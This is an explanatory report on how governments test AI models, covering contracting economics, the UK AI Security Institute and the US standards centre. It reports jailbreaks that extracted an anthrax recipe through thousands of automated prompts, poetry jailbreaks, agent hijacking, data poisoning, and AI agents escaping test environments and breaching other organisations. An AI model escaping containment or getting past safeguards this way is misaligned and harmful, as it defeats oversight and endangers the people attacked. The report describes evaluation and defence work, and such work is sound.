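# Government Capacity for AI Safety Research: In-House Work, Contracts and Outsourced Evaluations

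## What a government can do itself, buy or fund

Government capacity for AI safety research is a state's ability to find out how dangerous an AI model is, and how to make it safer, using its own staff or outsiders it pays. The models are general-purpose systems, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, and even their makers may not know everything they can do. Private companies have most of the leading models and much of the expertise needed to study them.

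A ministry that wants to know whether a new model would help a novice in biology to engineer a harmful pathogen must decide who will test it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, uses this case to show how much such a test can involve: questions from subject specialists, prompting strategies, perhaps classified data on pathogens that people have already engineered, and an attempt to get round the safeguards that the company built into the model. A ministry may well employ virologists with security clearances but nobody who knows how to get the best out of a language model. The company that built the model is likely to have people with that skill but no virologists with clearances.

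### Evaluation, elicitation and access

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Elicitation means drawing out the model's full ability with better prompts, outside tools, more computing time or further training. Testers need both because a poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

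How far elicitation can go depends on what the company lets the testers see and touch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets testers send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Testers may also get a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.
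- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text. It can also let testers train the model further on data of their own.
- White-box access opens the internal workings in full. Testers can read and change the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs), use the gradients (which show how a small change in each part of the network would alter the result), and set their own objective for further training.

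A test that finds no harmful behaviour is stronger evidence when the testers have deeper access to the model. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a black-box result depends heavily on which prompts they think of. Further training can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because a tester who sees the output probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of this risk, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface.

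Third-party evaluators currently tend to get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also get little time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run tests that failed.

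### Three steps, and who can own each

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any evaluation or audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence. A different body can be responsible for each step. The paper compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps of certifying a new civil aircraft as airworthy. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

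Across the nine regimes, the state tended to do more where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were expensive to check. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes worked well, so their comparison shows how governments have usually divided the work and is weaker evidence of how they should divide it.

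The steps are also hard to separate. As Thurnherr and colleagues point out, a person who judges a result may need to know in detail which techniques the test's developers tried, what access they had and how expert they were. When testers develop an elicitation method by hand, trying one approach after another on a particular model, they need about as much access to develop the test as to run it. A ministry that hands over development and keeps only the judging has to insist on thorough documentation so that it understands how the results were produced.

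### Four arrangements

For the development step, Thurnherr and colleagues describe four arrangements. The pathogen question could go to any of them.

A government institute can build the whole test itself. Its staff can work with classified data and have no commercial tie to the company whose model they test. In-house testing takes a lot of public money and staff, and it does little to help a field of outside evaluators grow.

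The institute can also hire contractors to work with its own staff. For example, microbiologists on contract might write the questions for a test while government staff build the rest of it. The government gains specialised skills and can still see how the work is going, but it has to coordinate two organisations.

With grants, the government pays universities or independent research groups and largely lets them direct the work. Several groups can then try unusual approaches and repeat each other's experiments. Quality is harder to control, however, because officials who were not involved in the development know less about what they have received.

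Finally, the AI company can do the work, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. This is often the cheapest option because the company has the expertise and full access to its own model. But it has an obvious interest in finding its model safe.

An outside evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. If it relies on fees from AI companies, it has a reason to please them, and so shares some of their conflict of interest even though it is a separate body. A ministry can also combine the arrangements, for example by funding an outside uplift study (an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it) while its own staff handle any work that requires classified data.

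### Why research is harder to buy than goods

A ministry buying laptops can specify the processor, memory and delivery date, and return the ones that don't work. Research is harder to buy this way. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), which the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission also signed, is the classic American treatment of the problem. It states that basic research does not respond to management by firm schedules, well-defined objectives or methods fixed in advance.

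An evaluation is somewhat easier to specify than basic research. A contract can set the subject, the number of questions and the deadline. It can't easily specify how hard and how cleverly the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and the result may depend on that. A report that found no dangerous ability can look much the same whether the model is harmless or the testers gave up early.

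In *The Proper Scope of Government*, the economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should contract the work out. They argue that the choice would make no difference if a contract could cover every eventuality, because employees and contractors could agree to the same duties. Real contracts are incomplete, so what matters is who has the right to decide everything they leave open.

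In their model, a manager runs the service and can put effort into two things. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e) but also lowers quality by b(e). Effort *i* goes into improving quality, and is worth β(i) after the expense of the improvement. The service's benefit to society and its running cost are then:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

The contract is too vague to require or forbid either kind of effort, so neither breaches it. The best amounts for society satisfy c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1. At those amounts, the benefit from the last unit of each kind of effort, minus any lost quality, equals its cost.

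A private contractor can cut costs without permission. He keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage to quality, so he cuts too much, stopping only at c′(e) = 1. To be paid for improving quality, he must bargain with the government, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore improves quality too little, stopping at ½β′(i) = 1. A government employee needs permission for either kind of change. The government can also replace her and keep part of her idea, so she bargains over only a fraction λ of the gain and receives half of that. She stops at (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 for cost cuts and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 for quality improvements. She does too little of both, but she never profits from a cut that harms the public more than it saves.

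For example, suppose a shortcut would save 10, reduce quality by 8, and take effort worth 5 to devise. The contractor gains 5 by taking it, while society as a whole loses 3. The employee would receive at most 1, half of the net gain of 2, which is less than her effort, so she doesn't devise it. Now suppose a quality improvement would be worth 10 and take effort worth 4. The contractor would receive half, or 5, and so makes the improvement. If λ is one half, the employee would receive only 2.5, so she doesn't make it and the public loses the benefit.

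In-house work is better when cost-cutting does serious harm to quality and either there is little room for improvement or staff have strong incentives. Contracting is better when a contract or competition can limit the harm, and when innovation matters. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, because a buyer can test a weapon against a performance requirement. They favour public employees for foreign policy, because nobody can write the tasks down in advance. The basic model does not show which is better for schools, where the potential for both damage and innovation is large.

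AI evaluations look to me-too cheap shortcuts in much the same way that schools do.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

As with schools, contracting out AI evaluations may lead to harmful cost-cutting, but it may also produce better methods. A contractor can save money by reusing old questions, running each one only once or stopping after the obvious prompts, and any of these shortcuts could cause it to miss a dangerous ability. But evaluation methods are still new, and a better one may be very valuable.

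The model assumes that government managers are easier to replace than private ones, which is open to dispute. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* offers another explanation for government managers' weak incentives, which is that they lack control rights and have softer budgets.

### Why the buyer needs experts

Hart and colleagues also assume that both sides can see how good the work is, even if neither could prove it in court. A ministry without specialists may not be able to judge this, and if it can't, it won't pay extra for improvements. In the example above, the contractor's reward for better work would then fall from 5 to nothing, while the shortcut would still save him 10. Contracting would keep its main danger without its main advantage. Competition is little help to such a buyer. Hart and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, whose patients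 often cannot tell when they have received worse care and so have no reason to go elsewhere.

This is the economic case for keeping some experts on the government's own staff, even when outsiders do most of the work. The Bureau of the Budget reached the same conclusion from experience. It wanted the federal government to keep relying heavily on contractors, but insisted that full-time officials decide what work to commission, supervise it and evaluate the results. It warned that without enough technical competence inside government, outside advice would become "de facto technical decisionmaking". It also recognized that a series of decisions to contract out, each sensible by itself, could leave nobody in government able to manage the contractors.

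Expertise alone does not ensure that a government oversees a contractor well. Hart and colleagues describe an immigration detention centre in New Jersey that the company ESMOR ran for the federal government. ESMOR used leeway in its contract to hire former warehouse guards, and it violated the contract's training requirements. Federal officials worked on the premises, yet the government did not do all it could to enforce the contract, and a riot broke out in June 1995.

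Governments run serious technical research. GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969) reports that outside organisations handled 80 percent of the $10.3 billion the US government spent on research and development in 1962. That left about $2 billion for federal bodies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, employs hundreds of economists, who publish research and advise on policy.

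Other public bodies concentrate on buying and judging outside work well. NASA has described its in-house work as mostly supervising, integrating and administering contracts, plus a small amount of research where government laboratories had special competence. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. In a typical appraisal of a new drug, the manufacturer submits evidence, an independent academic group reviews it, and a NICE committee judges it.

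The Bureau of the Budget called the gap between public and private pay one of the most serious obstacles to recruiting and keeping first-class scientists. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) passed this complaint on to Congress and asked for federal salaries reasonably comparable with private ones.

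## Research by government staff at the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has tried to get round the pay problem by building a research institute, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), inside its civil service. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who test new models from the leading AI companies, often before release, and study how to make them safer. Few governments have put as much money or as many people into this work, so AISI is a good case for studying how much a state can learn using its own employees.

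### From taskforce to institute

The institute originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, Sunak recalls that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. The government set up a taskforce that year with £100 million, and in November Sunak announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

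To recruit specialists whom AI companies also wanted, the government exempted the institute from some of the civil service's usual rules on pay and hiring. Its salaries are still far below the industry's. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded and chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and its valuation was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

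Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. Hart and colleagues' model, in which people put in effort only for a share of the financial gain, describes such staff poorly. But some of the staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave, and the institute would then have to keep recruiting replacements.

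In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 staff in London, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports over 100 technical staff. They come from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies, and work alongside separate policy and operations teams.

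The same accounts show £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £60 million a year on average. The AI Security Institute's *About* page puts the figure at £66 million a year. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can give out over £15 million in grants. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years, it raises the £240 million total by half.

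The institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, now has a narrower remit. The minister who renamed it told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, especially those affecting national security. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* interprets the new name mainly as an attempt to please the new Trump administration, but also as a return to catastrophic risks.

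Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department that housed the institute. Responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Hogarth warned at the time, in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. AISI's interim director in May 2026 was Adam Beaumont, who came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

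### Choosing a model and getting access to it

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In its accounts, the department reports access agreements with the major developers. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have recently made such agreements. AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind also includes shared data and joint publications. In return, developers learn about faults in their models before criminals can find them.

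In its first year, the institute chose to test models that looked likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, judging partly by the computing power used to train them. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes that year, acknowledges that this method could miss other risky models. Ideally, staff would also retest a model after release, for instance when its developer connects it to web search or when outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities.

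Before writing any questions, staff map the steps by which a model could contribute to serious harm. They use this map, called the risk model, to decide which users to imitate and what to measure. If the concern is a criminal without training, the prompts should look like a beginner's, and staff may take them from recordings of real beginners using a model. If the concern is cyberattacks, a poor score in one branch of hacking is little reassurance, because AISI has found that a model's scores can differ greatly between branches. For abilities too dangerous to test directly, staff need a harmless substitute task and evidence that success at it is informative about the dangerous ability.

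### From the first tests to the fixes

Time before a release is short, so AISI designed its testing in three tiers, with the more expensive work reserved for models that give cause for concern:

- Light tests are automatic. Staff can run large numbers of them across many subjects within a few days, and finish the checking and the report in one to two weeks. Accuracy is low, and the tests may miss the most advanced things that the model can do.
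- Standard tests follow when the light ones suggest that a model has clearly moved ahead of its predecessors in a dangerous field. Staff work on elicitation by hand, devise new attacks on the safeguards, study individual successes and failures, and bring in some subject experts. This takes another one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests follow a large jump in ability or a worrying result from the standard tests. They include full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

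This saves effort, but a light test that wrongly finds nothing could end the process before more thorough testing. When the institute described the scheme, which it called a pilot, how well the light tests predict the results of the thorough ones was still an open scientific question. Under this scheme, the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be enough for the light tests and little else. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning in July 2026 that evaluations with small computing budgets can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack.

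To elicit a model's abilities, staff reword the prompts and adjust settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. They may train the model further on material from the relevant field, or bypass its safeguards to reach abilities these would hide. They also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, feeds its results back to it and lets it work through a task in many steps.

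Elicitation can exaggerate a model's abilities as well as miss them. If staff refine their prompts on the same twenty questions they later use for scoring, the score partly reflects how well the prompts fit those questions. AISI therefore uses one set of tasks for elicitation and another for the final test. Even so, it wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

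The tests vary by subject. Many are open-ended questions that a person might ask an expert. Specialists write a marking guide for each question, a language model marks the answers, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. For hacking, the institute often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) must get into a computer system and find a hidden string of text. Software can score these exercises by checking whether the agent found the string. Red-teamers may take a model through the steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Staff then compare the results with those of people or earlier models, because a score is hard to interpret by itself.

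When the red team finds a way past the safeguards, it sends the result to the developer. The New York Times watched four team members try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said developers try to fix such problems and then report back.

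AISI does not certify a model as safe at the end of this process. It considered the science too young for anyone to give that assurance.

### Inspect

AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework that it built and offers for free. Inspect handles the tasks common to evaluations on different subjects, such as sending questions, keeping a conversation going over several turns, giving an agent its tools and marking the answers. This lets a biologist or a security researcher concentrate on the questions. The institute has since added related tools, including InspectCyber and ControlArena.

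Governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri add non-profit AI safety groups to the list. Thurnherr and colleagues had described in-house testing as weak partly because it does little for outside evaluators. Inspect partly addresses this, because the government pays for the software once and everyone else can use it. But it doesn't give outsiders the institute's access to unreleased models or the test questions the institute keeps private.

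### What the tests have found

AISI published its first results in May 2024, on five models that were already public. Several had PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology and could solve simple to intermediate hacking exercises. None could carry out long tasks without human oversight. They made good plans but failed to correct early mistakes or wrongly treated parts of the work as finished. Simple jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, worked on all five.

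By the end of 2025, staff had tested more than 30 models. They drew on two years of this work for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Beaumont presents as the British government's first account of its kind. The report found that models were rapidly getting better at hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and that safeguards had also improved. Tracking these trends requires the same group to test successive generations of models in comparable ways, which is easier for a permanent institute than for a contractor hired for one year.

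The best models can now complete some long tasks. One of AISI's hardest tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. The increase by itself is weak evidence that the later version is more capable, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. It is far more important that a model could finish at all, given what the institute had found two years earlier.

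AISI has also reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's report came after Anthropic admitted that agents had escaped from test environments and breached other organisations. Government testers who run such agents have to contain them, just as companies do.

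Safeguards have improved since 2024, when simple prompts could get past them. In the spring of 2026 Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is still not long for a determined attacker, and the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. In 2025 its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. That year it also helped Anthropic study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds material to a model's training data to create a hidden weakness. The study, which Beaumont describes as the largest of its kind to date, found that even a tiny amount of corrupted data can affect the finished model.

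Other experiments measure AI's effects on people. A 2025 study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, examined what makes AI systems persuasive. The institute found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

### What government staff add

The case for in-house work is stronger if AISI finds things that developers and private evaluators miss. The evidence that it finds things developers miss is fairly good. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users to develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all before release. OpenAI has its own safety teams and strong reasons to avoid such a scandal, but these weaknesses were still present when AISI tested the model. CEPA's article is an opinion piece by the holder of a Google policy fellowship, and Google is one of the companies that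 AISI tests. But Beaumont's account of the work with OpenAI and Anthropic supports the same conclusion.

It is harder to show that government staff find more than private evaluators would. That would require testing both groups with the same model, access and time. People outside government can also find jailbreaks. Academics in Italy got bomb-making instructions out of a model by writing their requests as poetry, and AISI worked with Grey Swan, a private company, on an exercise that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't judge its full record.

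AISI's clearest advantages come from being part of the state. Staff can use secret information about weapons and attackers to design tests, and they can pass on results that would be dangerous to publish. AISI's standing has also helped it get access to models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The findings gave other governments a measurement from a body with no commercial interest in the model, although Anthropic had already decided that it was too dangerous to release.

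In-house staff also give ministers someone to consult. On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors sent the prime minister a letter, published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham used it at once before a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors were "highly uncertain" but thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Bureau of the Budget wanted full-time officials to be able to make this kind of judgement. A contractor could have written a similar letter, but the prime minister would have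 needed someone to advise him on whether to believe it.

AISI can't block a release or order a company to change a model, which limits how much harm its advice can prevent. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief that the institute's pre-release testing did not stop Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Because AISI focuses on national security, it also leaves some harms to other parts of government.

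### Outside help

AISI still relies on people it does not employ. It needs subject specialists to write marking guides and check that its substitute tasks are realistic, and volunteers to take part in uplift studies. Outside research teams collaborate with it, and companies like Grey Swan supply extra red-teamers. Other specialist evaluators cover some risks in more depth. CEPA's examples are METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests whether models could copy themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

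A model's developer holds much of the information that AISI's staff want about it. The institute describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged", but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. The two accounts may refer to different companies or different kinds of information. If the newspaper's report is true of most developers, staff often have to infer from a model's behaviour what its developer could tell them.

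### Access without legal power

Britain has no law requiring a company to give AISI a model. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, said the government intended to make the voluntary agreements compulsory. It had not done so by autumn 2026, when the weakness of the voluntary system became clear.

Until then the arrangement had mostly worked. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it had for the first time left AISI out of its pre-release tests. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among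 US technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, only the week before, ahead of its public release. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* also carries the statement.

Before the end of the month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from either company. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share them with AISI before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither decision was about the quality of the institute's work. The institute still had its staff, its computers and its £66 million a year in September, but for a few weeks these were much less useful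 for testing the newest American models.

A legal duty would be of limited help. It could bind companies that want to sell in Britain, but a company might respond by releasing a model there later or not at all, and a foreign government could still forbid it to share a model early. The British government has not committed to imposing one. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a committee of MPs on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November after the US government had changed its position, still think that early access to the newest models is an insecure basis for the institute, and want it to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies.

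## A small US testing centre and its outside partners

The US government has gained access to American models more easily than Britain has. Five large developers have agreed to let a small centre in the Commerce Department test their models, and no foreign government is blocking access. The centre's difficulties are with money, staff and its own political leaders. It makes up for its small size with help from the companies whose models it tests, AISI, and a private firm that builds tests.

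### From "Safety" to "Super Intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of an executive order on AI. The administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to a timeline by EA Crux Project, but the institute continued to operate.

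In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift in focus towards the potential of commercial AI, though staff would still evaluate the safety and weaknesses of AI systems.

In late September 2026 Trump ordered government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. By 12 October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. For now, the new term covers the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The name therefore doesn't limit the centre to more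 advanced systems.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's official tasks, which include both testing and promotion. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. They examine foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. They also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international standards. The first of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in a March 2026 presentation was supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, which a damaging test result on an American model would make harder.

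The centre also cannot compel companies to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press uses as a comparison, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that carmakers must meet. CAISI can test AI models and publish the results if developers cooperate, but the standards it helps write are voluntary.

### Ten million dollars a year

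The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November 2026). NIST's page on the centre doesn't give the number of staff. If each person cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people, fewer than half of AISI's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing time or contractors.

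The centre has colleagues elsewhere in NIST who work on AI. NIST says another division has announced a programme in which researchers can volunteer their models for testing in a closed environment. Such programmes measure how well models perform various tasks, which is useful experience but different from testing whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre tests its models. OpenAI has benefited from the centre's work, and a developer may also find that customers and officials trust a government test more than the developer's own.

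### Testing American models

The institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Under these agreements staff can test models with reduced safeguards. NIST had counted more than 40 completed evaluations by then, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

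The agreements also bring in the companies' expertise. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft promises technical knowledge and experience of running AI systems to help improve evaluation methods. This is valuable for a centre with so little money, but it means that developers help design the methods the government uses to examine them.

OpenAI's account of one joint project, reported by CyberScoop, is the best evidence that the centre can find problems a developer has missed. The work with NIST uncovered two new security flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Researchers then found they could combine the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker corrupts the material an AI agent reads in order to redirect it. A sophisticated attacker could have taken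 control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

The centre also worked with AISI from early on. In November and December 2024 they published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These appear to be the only tests of particular American models in NIST's list of the centre's publications, which otherwise has reports on Chinese models, guidance and news of agreements. Given the count of more than 40 evaluations, most of the centre's results seem never to have been made public.

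### Measuring Chinese models

Most of the Chinese models that the centre has reported on are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone can download and run them. The centre needs no agreement with the developer to test such a model. In principle, it can have white-box access if it pays for the computers, and no company can withdraw that access.

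The reports cover several DeepSeek models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model, which the centre tested in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. By the spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro had taken that position. The centre tested it in April, and NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) on 1 May. The main result, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, was that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

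To express a gap in months, the centre first needs a single scale for models that may have taken different tests. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. NIST (2026) explains, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, that 400 points on its scale correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If *p* is the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty *d*, then:

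log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = (θ − d) / 400

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A model 200 points higher has about a 76 percent chance, and one 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance, or odds of ten to one. The centre plots the best American and Chinese models by date. A lag of eight months means roughly that the best Chinese model scores as well as the best American model did eight months earlier.

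The size of such a gap depends on which tasks go into the scale and how hard the testers try with each model. If staff know American models better and get more out of them, the gap will look wider than it is. A centre with a duty to promote American AI also has an interest in a wide gap. Outsiders can download the open-weight model and repeat any test whose questions are public, but they can't check the centre's unpublished work on American models.

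The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 covers security and safeguards as well as ability. NIST used both the centre's tests and Z.ai's own reported results. Using Z.ai's figures saves money, but the company has an interest in reporting good ones. The centre found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. This protection is limited because people who run the model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

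In the same month, the centre and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July. They found that it was behind the leading American models, according to AISI. Despite this cooperation, the Trump administration asked American developers about two months later to keep their new models from AISI.

The centre also studies how to test models. In one paper, it argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, and in another it collects practitioners' methods for monitoring AI systems already in use. It has written about models that cheat in tests of AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that nobody has a standard process for testing how safely agents act, which is partly why this work matters. A test that checks only whether an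 agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way. Research on such problems costs far less than testing every model, and other evaluators can use it.

### DualChem: a test built with Scale AI

Chemistry tests need expert chemists to write and check the questions, and a small centre is unlikely to have many. In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds testing and evaluation systems for public and private customers. They signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together.

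Their first benchmark (a standard set of test questions) came out in October 2026, about 20 months later. Scale had asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's researchers worked with the centre's staff. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem as 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis methods. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

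Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose. One example is a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce something useful or harmful. A model that refuses all such questions would be useless to chemists, so the benchmark tests both whether the model answers correctly and whether it handles the risk sensibly.

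Scale ran about 30 leading models through the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models' assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

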